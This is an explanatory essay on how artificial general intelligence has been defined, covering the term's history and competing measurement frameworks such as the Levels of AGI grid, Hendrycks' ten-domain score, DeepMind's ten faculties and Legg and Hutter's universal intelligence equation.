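# What artificial general intelligence means, and whether it could make humans obsolete

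## Where the term comes from and the distinctions it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with the breadth of human ability. Chess programs and translation programs each do one task, but an AGI would do both, and would also draft a contract, plan a journey and work out why an experiment had failed. *Artificial general intelligence*, an explainer from the engineers' professional body IEEE, defines the goal as a machine whose competence carries over from one task to the next, including problems its builders did not train it for.

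That much is widely agreed, but it leaves most of the definition open. Human ability varies enormously, so a definition has to specify whether the machine must match a typical adult, a competent professional, or the best specialist in every field at once. It also has to specify whether the tasks include those that need a body, such as cooking a meal or mending a car. A person can pick up a new card game from a few minutes' explanation, and it is unclear whether a machine that needs a million practice games to play as well has the same ability. IEEE lists embodiment and speed of learning among the points still in dispute, along with whether the ability to take over paid work is the right measure. Researchers have not agreed on a test that would show a system had reached artificial general intelligence.

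### The history of the name

The ambition is much older than the term "artificial general intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten men spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, working from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve the "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", and they hoped for a significant advance on at least one of these by the end of the summer. The proposal did not call this intelligence "general", which would have been redundant because "artificial intelligence" then referred to the whole ambition.

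Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. They did not, funders lost patience, and by the 1990s most of the field had turned to individual problems whose solutions it could sell. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives chess, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving as examples of where this approach succeeded, producing systems that show intelligence only in their own domains. People who still wanted to pursue the original goal therefore needed a new term for it.

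The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, was worried about war and was not trying to build AGI. He used the term for systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could "replace human brains" in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. He reasoned that people limit the pace of an arms race because they get tired, make mistakes, go home, and resist being herded into senseless wars, and that a war machine that runs itself would not have these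 limits. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military", so its readers would not guess that he was writing about an arms race.

The term as people use it today comes from a second, independent coinage. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date this to 2001.) Goertzel did not love the name, but he preferred it to "strong AI". He thought the opposite, "weak",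 was an insulting word for a machine that plays chess as well as Deep Blue did, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for the view that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He also saw problems with the new name, because no real intelligence is totally general and nobody has a clear idea what intelligence is, though Legg had helped collect more than seventy definitions.

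Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, presented the term as a name for a previously unnamed body of work "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". The book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. The book's editors cared most about machines that learn, whereas Gubrud cared most about machines that could stand in for people at work. A machine that had the skills of every existing job but could never learn another would meet most of Gubrud's definition but fail the book's.

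For some years, only a small group at the edge of the field used the term. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, Goertzel said he discovered at a first workshop in 2006 that many researchers were hiding AGI projects to protect their reputations. Annual conferences began in 2008.

Start-ups and large companies, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, are now openly racing towards AGI, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025). The article dates the term to the mid-20th century, but only the ambition is that old, and the term appeared some forty years later. It reports that the range of tasks AGI is expected to do has narrowed from anything a person can do, including car repairs, to anything a person can do at a computer, and then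 to the economically valuable part of that. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the last version in its charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" to offer. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites OpenAI and Meta as evidence that the term has no precise meaning and that those who use it pick whatever definition suits their finances. This is hard to fault as a description of how companies use the term. When the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia declared in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. However, several research groups have written definitions exact enough to score a machine against.

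### Narrow, general and superhuman

The usual opposite of AGI is narrow AI, which performs well in one domain but cannot transfer its skill to others. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Google's AlphaZero, which mastered Go and shogi as well as chess, is a little less narrow. Superintelligence is a level beyond AGI and means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces this sense of the word to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who included scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom among the things such an intellect would do better than people. Bostrom used it in place of "ultraintelligence", the term in I. J. Good's 1965 argument that machines able to improve machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

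Writers often use these terms interchangeably, a habit criticized in the same paper. The United States government added another usage on 29 September 2026, when the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal language. The linguist Thorne (2026), in *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, observes that the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one, presumably including spam filters. The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. In early December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI". AI developers still usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect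 beyond human abilities.

The terms "narrow," "general" and "super" intelligence mix two separate measurements, though many popular accounts present them as steps on a single scale. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and level is how well it does each of them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, separates the two with a pair of examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, were barely articulate but general, because a user could ask them about anything.

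These distinctions can be shown on a chart with range along the bottom and skill up the side. The calculator and Deep Blue are at the top left, and an early language model is at the bottom right. AGI is on the right at about human skill, and superintelligence is above it. *AI as IA* (2025) reports that Bostrom calls the top left corner "domain-specific" superintelligence. That phrase is accurate enough, but "superhuman narrow AI" is safer because it is harder to confuse with superintelligence in general.

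Some of the disagreement over language models comes from using one measure where two are needed. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* classes generative AI, which produces text and images, as narrow AI. It defines AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, and with only those two categories, any system that falls short of AGI counts as narrow, however wide its range. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes the opposite view and told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. He argues that predicting the next word is an unusual narrow task, because a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world to do it well, and users can then ask it for an open-ended range of things. Musser adds that language is a separate faculty in people, since patients with brain damage can lose their words and still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera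 y Arcas replies that language models show no such clean division. He makes a good case that early language models were broad enough to belong on the right of the chart, but he does not show that they belonged very high on it, and most definitions of AGI require both.

Generality comes in degrees, for people as well as machines, and Goertzel has proposed a formal measure of it that is distinct from the degree of intelligence. A system's level of ability also varies by task. It may be far above the human standard in some areas and below it in others, which researchers call a jagged profile. Gubrud expected something like this in 1997, when he wrote that AI would probably be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would evolve in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". He also doubted that a machine with human intelligence would perform only as well as a human, because it would not tire,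 it would have instant access to databases and fast arithmetic, and its owners could copy it without a twenty-year education. If he was right, there may never be a time when a machine is exactly as able as a person.

### The vocabulary of testing

Researchers have to test a real system to place it on such a chart. A model is the trained program, which takes an input such as a question and returns an output. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems; Science News likens benchmarks to student exams. If a model has already seen the test questions, its score means little. Researchers call this contamination, and Burnell and colleagues therefore want test questions that developers never see. A human baseline is the group of people who take the same test for comparison. The DeepMind team propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education,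 working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. The choice of group matters because a system that beats its median member may still lose to any specialist.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as operating a computer to book a flight. Developers usually make one by wrapping a model in software that lets it plan, use tools and keep notes. The software around a model, whether in a test or in ordinary use, is called its harness, and it can greatly affect the model's results. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar game-like environments and has to work out the goal itself. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness. AGI Society reports that it scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

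Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to the product people use. They admit the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more or less intelligent depending on what surrounds it, as if a person became cleverer when handed a calculator. The score with tools is the relevant one for predicting what a system will do to an industry, but it may overstate how well the model can cope unaided with something new.

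### Three families of definition

Most technical definitions of AGI belong to one of three families. The first defines AGI as a machine that matches human mental abilities, and researchers test for it by comparing the machine with people on each ability. The second defines it as a machine that learns new things efficiently, and researchers test for it with problems unlike any the machine has met. The third defines it in terms of paid work, and the test is whether the machine can do people's jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise treats AGI as a set of related concepts with no single threshold, and attributes much of the disagreement about when it will arrive to people forecasting different things.

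More capable machines will not necessarily end the disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a 2023 dispute that arose when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. The paper compares "intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called contested concepts, words of praise that people use in competing ways, knowing that others use them differently. That is a fair description of how the word is used in public argument. But once a definition specifies the tasks, the level of performance and the humans used for comparison, test results can count for or against a claim that a system meets it.

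The first question is what a machine would have to do to count as artificial general intelligence, and whether any machine does it yet. The second is whether such a machine could make humans obsolete, and in what sense. Gubrud raised both in his 1997 paper, where he gave a definition and asked how anyone would organise "the welfare of former wage-earners".

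## AGI as matching human abilities

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Position*, a DeepMind paper Legg co-authored, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out that this description doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Definitions of AGI differ enough on these points that the same machine can meet one and fail another.

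### Which people

Suppose a machine reads Finnish about as well as a person after a year of evening classes. It would read Finnish better than almost everyone in a random sample of the world's adults, because most of them know none, but worse than almost everyone who uses the language for a living.

Morris and colleagues use the harder comparison, ranking a machine only against adults who have the skill in question. For example, they compare its English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. For occupational skills, this is close to another common standard, the typical member of a profession. Most adults who can draft a contract are lawyers, so a machine in the middle of that group drafts about as well as an ordinary lawyer.

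Burnell and colleagues propose an easier standard for specialist skills, a representative sample of adults with a secondary education. They want the sample to capture the full range of human ability, but also to consist of people whose knowledge is fully developed, which depends largely on schooling. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a third standard, "a well-educated adult". This is more demanding than it sounds, because a full score on the paper's tests requires mastery of every ability on its list, which many people with degrees lack. It does not, however, require the combined knowledge of all educated people.

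Requiring a machine to match people on every ability at once sets a stricter standard still, because a machine that reached the human median on all of them would be more evenly able than most people. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten of their mental faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but if the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share is larger, though still well short of half.

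### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them for defining AGI. A definition should concern what a machine can do, not how it does it, which makes consciousness irrelevant. It should cover both how many kinds of task the machine can do and how well it does them. It should include metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but it need not include physical ones. A machine that is able to do the tasks should qualify even if no one has deployed it. The tests should use tasks that people value in real life. A definition should also mark stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point.

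The result is a grid whose rows are levels of performance and whose two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples in it date from September 2023. Later researchers, including Burnell and colleagues, use the grid as a starting point.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
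| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet (superintelligence) |

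A general system is rated by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. The language models of 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated as "Emerging AGI" overall. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. They place OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, two levels higher, at Exceptional.

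The grid also separates ability from autonomy, with a second scale that runs from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Higher ability makes the later stages possible, but the owner of a very able system may still choose to use it only as a tool.

The grid lacks a test. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or set the share of them that a machine must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. The human baseline is also hard to apply consistently. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but the grid calls for a comparison with people who can draw, not with the general public.

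A machine could also pass the "most tasks" rule while failing completely at an essential ability, such as remembering what happened yesterday, if only a few of the tasks required it. To catch such a failure, a definition needs a list of abilities and a score for each.

### Ten domains and a score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list from the psychology of intelligence testing. For more than a century, psychologists have given people large collections of mental tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, but less reliably do well on a test of rotating shapes in their heads, the two vocabulary tests probably draw on one ability and the shape-rotation test on a different one.

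The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists, arranges the results in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major individual intelligence tests now follow this scheme. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad abilities by Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. The AGI definition leaves out specialist knowledge, as well as smell, touch and bodily movement, which belong to the body more than the mind. It also splits McGrew's long-term storage and retrieval into two abilities.

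Each of the ten domains is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
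| Mathematics | Find the constant that gives an integral a certain value | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around a fixed meeting | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
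| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The percentages are shares of tasks, weighted by domain. GPT-5's 4% for vision means it earned four of the ten points available, not that it saw better than 40% of people.

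Each domain has parts with their own weights. In reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, half marks for finding hidden rules, and none for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Both models lost all four points for retrieval accuracy because they often made things up. In one test question, the model is asked how Napoleon won his South African campaign and should answer that he never fought one.

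The most striking result is GPT-5's zero for storage. The model could use a long document during a conversation, but it had no lasting memory for what it learned. Users worked around this by supplying all the background again each time, and they made up for its unreliable recall by connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make a system look more general than it is. A very long input takes a lot of computation and cannot hold weeks of accumulated experience.

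The definition specifies tasks, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a machine by hand and use better questions as they become available, which should make the definition hard to cheat and slow to go out of date. The drawback is that two graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition also does not specify whether a machine must act unprompted or may wait for a person to set each task.

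These scores describe older models. Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used their figures in November 2026. A newer model would almost certainly score higher. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 in an agentic harness to improve on GPT-5, especially on memory. GPT-5's zero for adaptation also looks out of date, given the results that AGI Society reports for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But how much credit a harness should get for memory depends on whether its stored notes count as an ability of the system or as another contortion, which new test results can't settle.

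### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against taking a total score of 57% to mean that a machine is more than halfway to AGI. They write that a system with 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, locates the problem in the use of an ordinary average, which lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. The geometric mean does not allow this. To calculate it for ten domains, one multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. With each domain on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's calculation is

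(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0.

One zero wipes out everything else. Fourati treats the ordinary and geometric means as two members of a family, with a parameter *p* that controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

M(*p*) = ((s₁^*p* + s₂^*p* + … + s₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati averages M(*p*) over the range from −1 to 1 and calls the result a coherence-based score. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

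The argument for this approach is that mental abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, and a month-long project needs some record of the previous week. A machine that lacks one of these will fail at many tasks that seem to depend on other abilities. This is a good reason to distrust the ordinary average, but the replacement figures are fragile.

Fourati's own table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although the true value is zero. The difference comes from a technical adjustment that replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, a millionth of full marks, to keep the formula from breaking down. With a number a thousand times smaller, the 16% would fall by half. (His table also starts from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.)

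Small decisions by the graders matter even more, though they don't change how well the model remembers. If they had given GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage, its geometric mean would have risen from zero to about 49%. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept storage and retrieval together as one domain, as McGrew's list does, no domain would have scored zero, and the geometric mean of the nine domains would have been about 54%.

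Fourati supports the 24% by noting that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. He accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence. His comparison of the ordinary and geometric means is most useful as a warning, because a large gap between them means the system has a serious weakness, which its profile will show.

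### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues give up the single score. Their framework of March 2026 sorts human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

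The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic eight at once.

To evaluate a system, testers first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The questions stay private, and an independent party checks both the questions and the results. The testers then give the same tasks to the human sample. Finally, they work out what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty and publish the ten results as a profile, with a margin of uncertainty around each.

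The main advance is comparing the machine with people who have taken the same test. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. That definition treats a well-educated adult as an ideal who gets everything right. Real adults make mistakes, so a machine that scores 80% on some task may do better than most of them.

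The two lists of abilities also differ. The DeepMind framework tests attention, including the ability to ignore distractions, and whether a system knows the limits of its own knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate domain for either. They test social understanding in scattered places, for example through facial expressions in the vision domain, whereas the DeepMind framework treats it as a faculty of its own. The DeepMind list also includes control of a robot body, as one of the actions a system might generate, and useful forgetting, as part of memory.

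In the older definition, by Hendrycks and colleagues, speed counts for a tenth of the score, and literacy and mathematics together count for a fifth. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and they divide literacy and mathematics among perception, knowledge and other headings. The older definition has also been used to score real systems, while the profiles in Burnell and colleagues' DeepMind paper describe three imaginary ones. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are still missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

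The frameworks also treat tools differently. The DeepMind team test a whole system with its tools, so a model with a good note-taking program could get credit for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues try to measure the model's ability without such aids. The DeepMind approach is more informative for deciding whether to use a machine for a job, while the Hendrycks approach is better for predicting where the machine will fail when its notes are incomplete.

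### A famous proof and a row of coffee mugs

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Four days later, Google researchers published a test on which leading models still make mistakes about everyday pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions the proof in its opening paragraph for contrast. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

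The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 73.7%.

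Small differences in error rate matter much more when every answer has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it got right only sometimes. The models were rarely unable to do a whole type of task. In most of the families where a leading model made a mistake, it got just one of the four questions wrong.

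Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and many were near misses, such as a count off by one. More reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

The human results do not support the conclusion that these machines fall below human level at simple things. Four people tried the first question in each family, and on the questions that made it into the exam, a single person was right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on single attempts across the exam. The selection of questions also favoured the people, because at least one of a group of earlier models had to get each question wrong, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four people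 had solved its first question. Nobody asked the people to repeat their answers or attempt the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%. If human errors fell at random, a person who was right 90.8% of the time would get sixteen right in a row only about once in five tries.

The exam is better evidence of a difference in kind. Kelly and colleagues compared human and machine accuracy on 19 types of question, and the models tended to do worse on the types that people did better on. The correlation was −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

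The definitions handle today's jagged profile of abilities differently. In the Levels of AGI grid, a system can be Superhuman at some mathematics and much lower at vision, but its overall rating depends on an unspecified majority of tasks. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher. This cap is deliberate, since the scale is meant to measure human-level ability, but it means the score can't reflect mathematical ability beyond that level, which is the most remarkable thing about current systems. A DeepMind profile would show both the strength in mathematics and the weakness in vision, provided that the visual tests included enough of the kinds of questions that machines tend to get wrong.

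None of these definitions specifies how consistently a machine must succeed. Morris and colleagues treat reliability as part of performance, and they reject the claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI partly because a model that can do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet good enough at it. However, they do not say how often it must succeed. One success in a hundred attempts is enough for someone who wants a single proof, because a computer can check the result, but a 97% success rate may be too low for someone who wants a machine to read medication labels all day.

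### Whether human tests work on machines

The objection to using human intelligence tests on machines is that the tested abilities may not be connected to other abilities in a machine, as they are in people. Because of this connection, a psychologist can learn something about how a person will do at school or work from an hour or two of testing. For example, a person who can repeat a long string of digits backwards probably has a good working memory for other purposes too.

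Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. It has measurement invariance if it measures that ability in the same way in different groups, so that equal scores mean the same thing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the long record of intelligence tests establishes neither property for machines. Only the procedure carries over, in that two testers can give the same test in the same way. Morris and colleagues had already cautioned that many psychological tests may be invalid for computers and that researchers should check them first.

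The digit test shows the difficulty. A language model receives the whole string as input and can refer back to it at any time, so the test may reveal little about the model's ability to keep track of a complicated situation. A vocabulary test has a similar problem. A person's large vocabulary is partly a sign that they learned quickly from limited experience, but a language model has processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its vocabulary is no evidence of quick learning.

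The reversed pattern in *Humanity's First Exam* strengthens the objection. If the same tasks were hard for machines and people, only to a different degree, a human test would at least rank its questions correctly by difficulty. A tester could then stop asking about counting once a system had solved a difficult logic puzzle. With current models, a tester who did this would miss most of the errors.

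Researchers could study machines as psychologists studied people, by collecting many test results and finding which abilities go together, but the data are thin. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI (2026)* gathers scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 of the models have scores on all five of its core tests, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models predate the new ones. The models also come from just seven organisations, and those from the same developer are presumably more alike than a random sample would be. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which the abilities of AI systems rise together with the amount of computing used to train them. But this might show only that developers improve everything at once when they spend more, not that each machine has a general intelligence.

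A defender of the human-abilities approach can stop claiming that tests measure psychological traits in machines and look only at whether machines can do the tasks. People can remember a shopping list, and a machine either can or can't, regardless of whether the test measures "memory" in the machine. Both Burnell and colleagues and Morris and colleagues lean this way when they insist on judging a system by what it achieves, not how it works.

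The reply succeeds, but only by treating every test result as a fact about the tasks in the test. Researchers can then no longer infer how a system will perform on other tasks, which was the reason for using a theory of human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show how scores on the faculties they identify relate to performance in real work, and they regard testing a system in its intended job as indispensable.

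Failures are therefore more informative than passes. A machine that cannot recall yesterday's conversation lacks an ability nearly every adult has, so it does not match the full range of human abilities. Morris and colleagues likewise write that finding tasks people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to deny it a given level. Passing every test on the list shows only that a machine can do those tasks. To learn whether it could handle others, researchers would have to give it problems that neither it nor its developers had seen before.

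## AGI as the ability to learn new things

Some researchers would define intelligence entirely by how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, because a machine can be skilled at familiar ones without being good at learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the fullest version of this argument. People who play chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game. But a machine's developers can write their own knowledge of chess into it, or train it on so many positions that it rarely meets one unlike those it has seen.

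Chollet, then a researcher at Google, illustrates the training route with a simple program that stores situations from a video game, each paired with the right move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. With unlimited examples, the program could master any video game, but it still could not handle anything its examples did not cover. More data would raise its score without making it better at learning. Hand-written programs have the same limitation. If an engineer solves an IQ question and writes the answer as code, the engineer has shown intelligence, but the code is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

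No single task can therefore prove a machine intelligent, unless the task is to learn many new tasks. AI researchers have long complained that critics stop regarding an achievement as intelligent once a machine manages it. On Chollet's account, critics who admire chess champions but not chess programs are consistent, because only the champion had to learn. He does not object to measuring skill when skill is all anyone wants from the machine.

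### Legg and Hutter's equation

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already tried to express adaptability in mathematics. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part of that phrase into a term in an equation:

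Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence. The other terms are:

- π, the agent, which can be any program or person that receives information and chooses actions
- μ, an environment, such as a game, which responds to the agent's actions with new information and rewards
- V(π, μ), the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which can never exceed 1
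- K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment
- 2^(−K(μ)), the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit
- Σ, the sum over every environment a computer could simulate, of which there are infinitely many

K measures a string's complexity, not its length. A string of a trillion zeros is long, but a very short program can print it, so its K is small. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no short program that prints it, so its K is large.

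An example with only three environments, whose shortest descriptions are 2, 4 and 6 bits long, shows the effect of the weights. A specialist earns full reward in the simplest environment and none in the others, while a generalist earns half the reward in the simplest and full reward in the other two.

| Shortest description | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
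| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.25** | **about 0.20** |

The specialist wins, although it fails completely in two of the three environments. The 2-bit environment has four times the weight of the 4-bit one and sixteen times the weight of the 6-bit one, so the generalist can't make up elsewhere for what it loses there. In the full equation, complex environments count for more in total because there are so many of them, but each one still has very little weight, so a specialist in one of them scores badly. Chess takes many bits to describe, so Deep Blue's excellent play adds almost nothing to its score, and it scores little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score below a crude program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, and usually repeats whatever has worked.

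They chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights are indeed hard to justify for practical purposes. Betting on simple patterns may be reasonable when one knows nothing else, but that doesn't make a simple environment more important than a complicated one such as a hospital.

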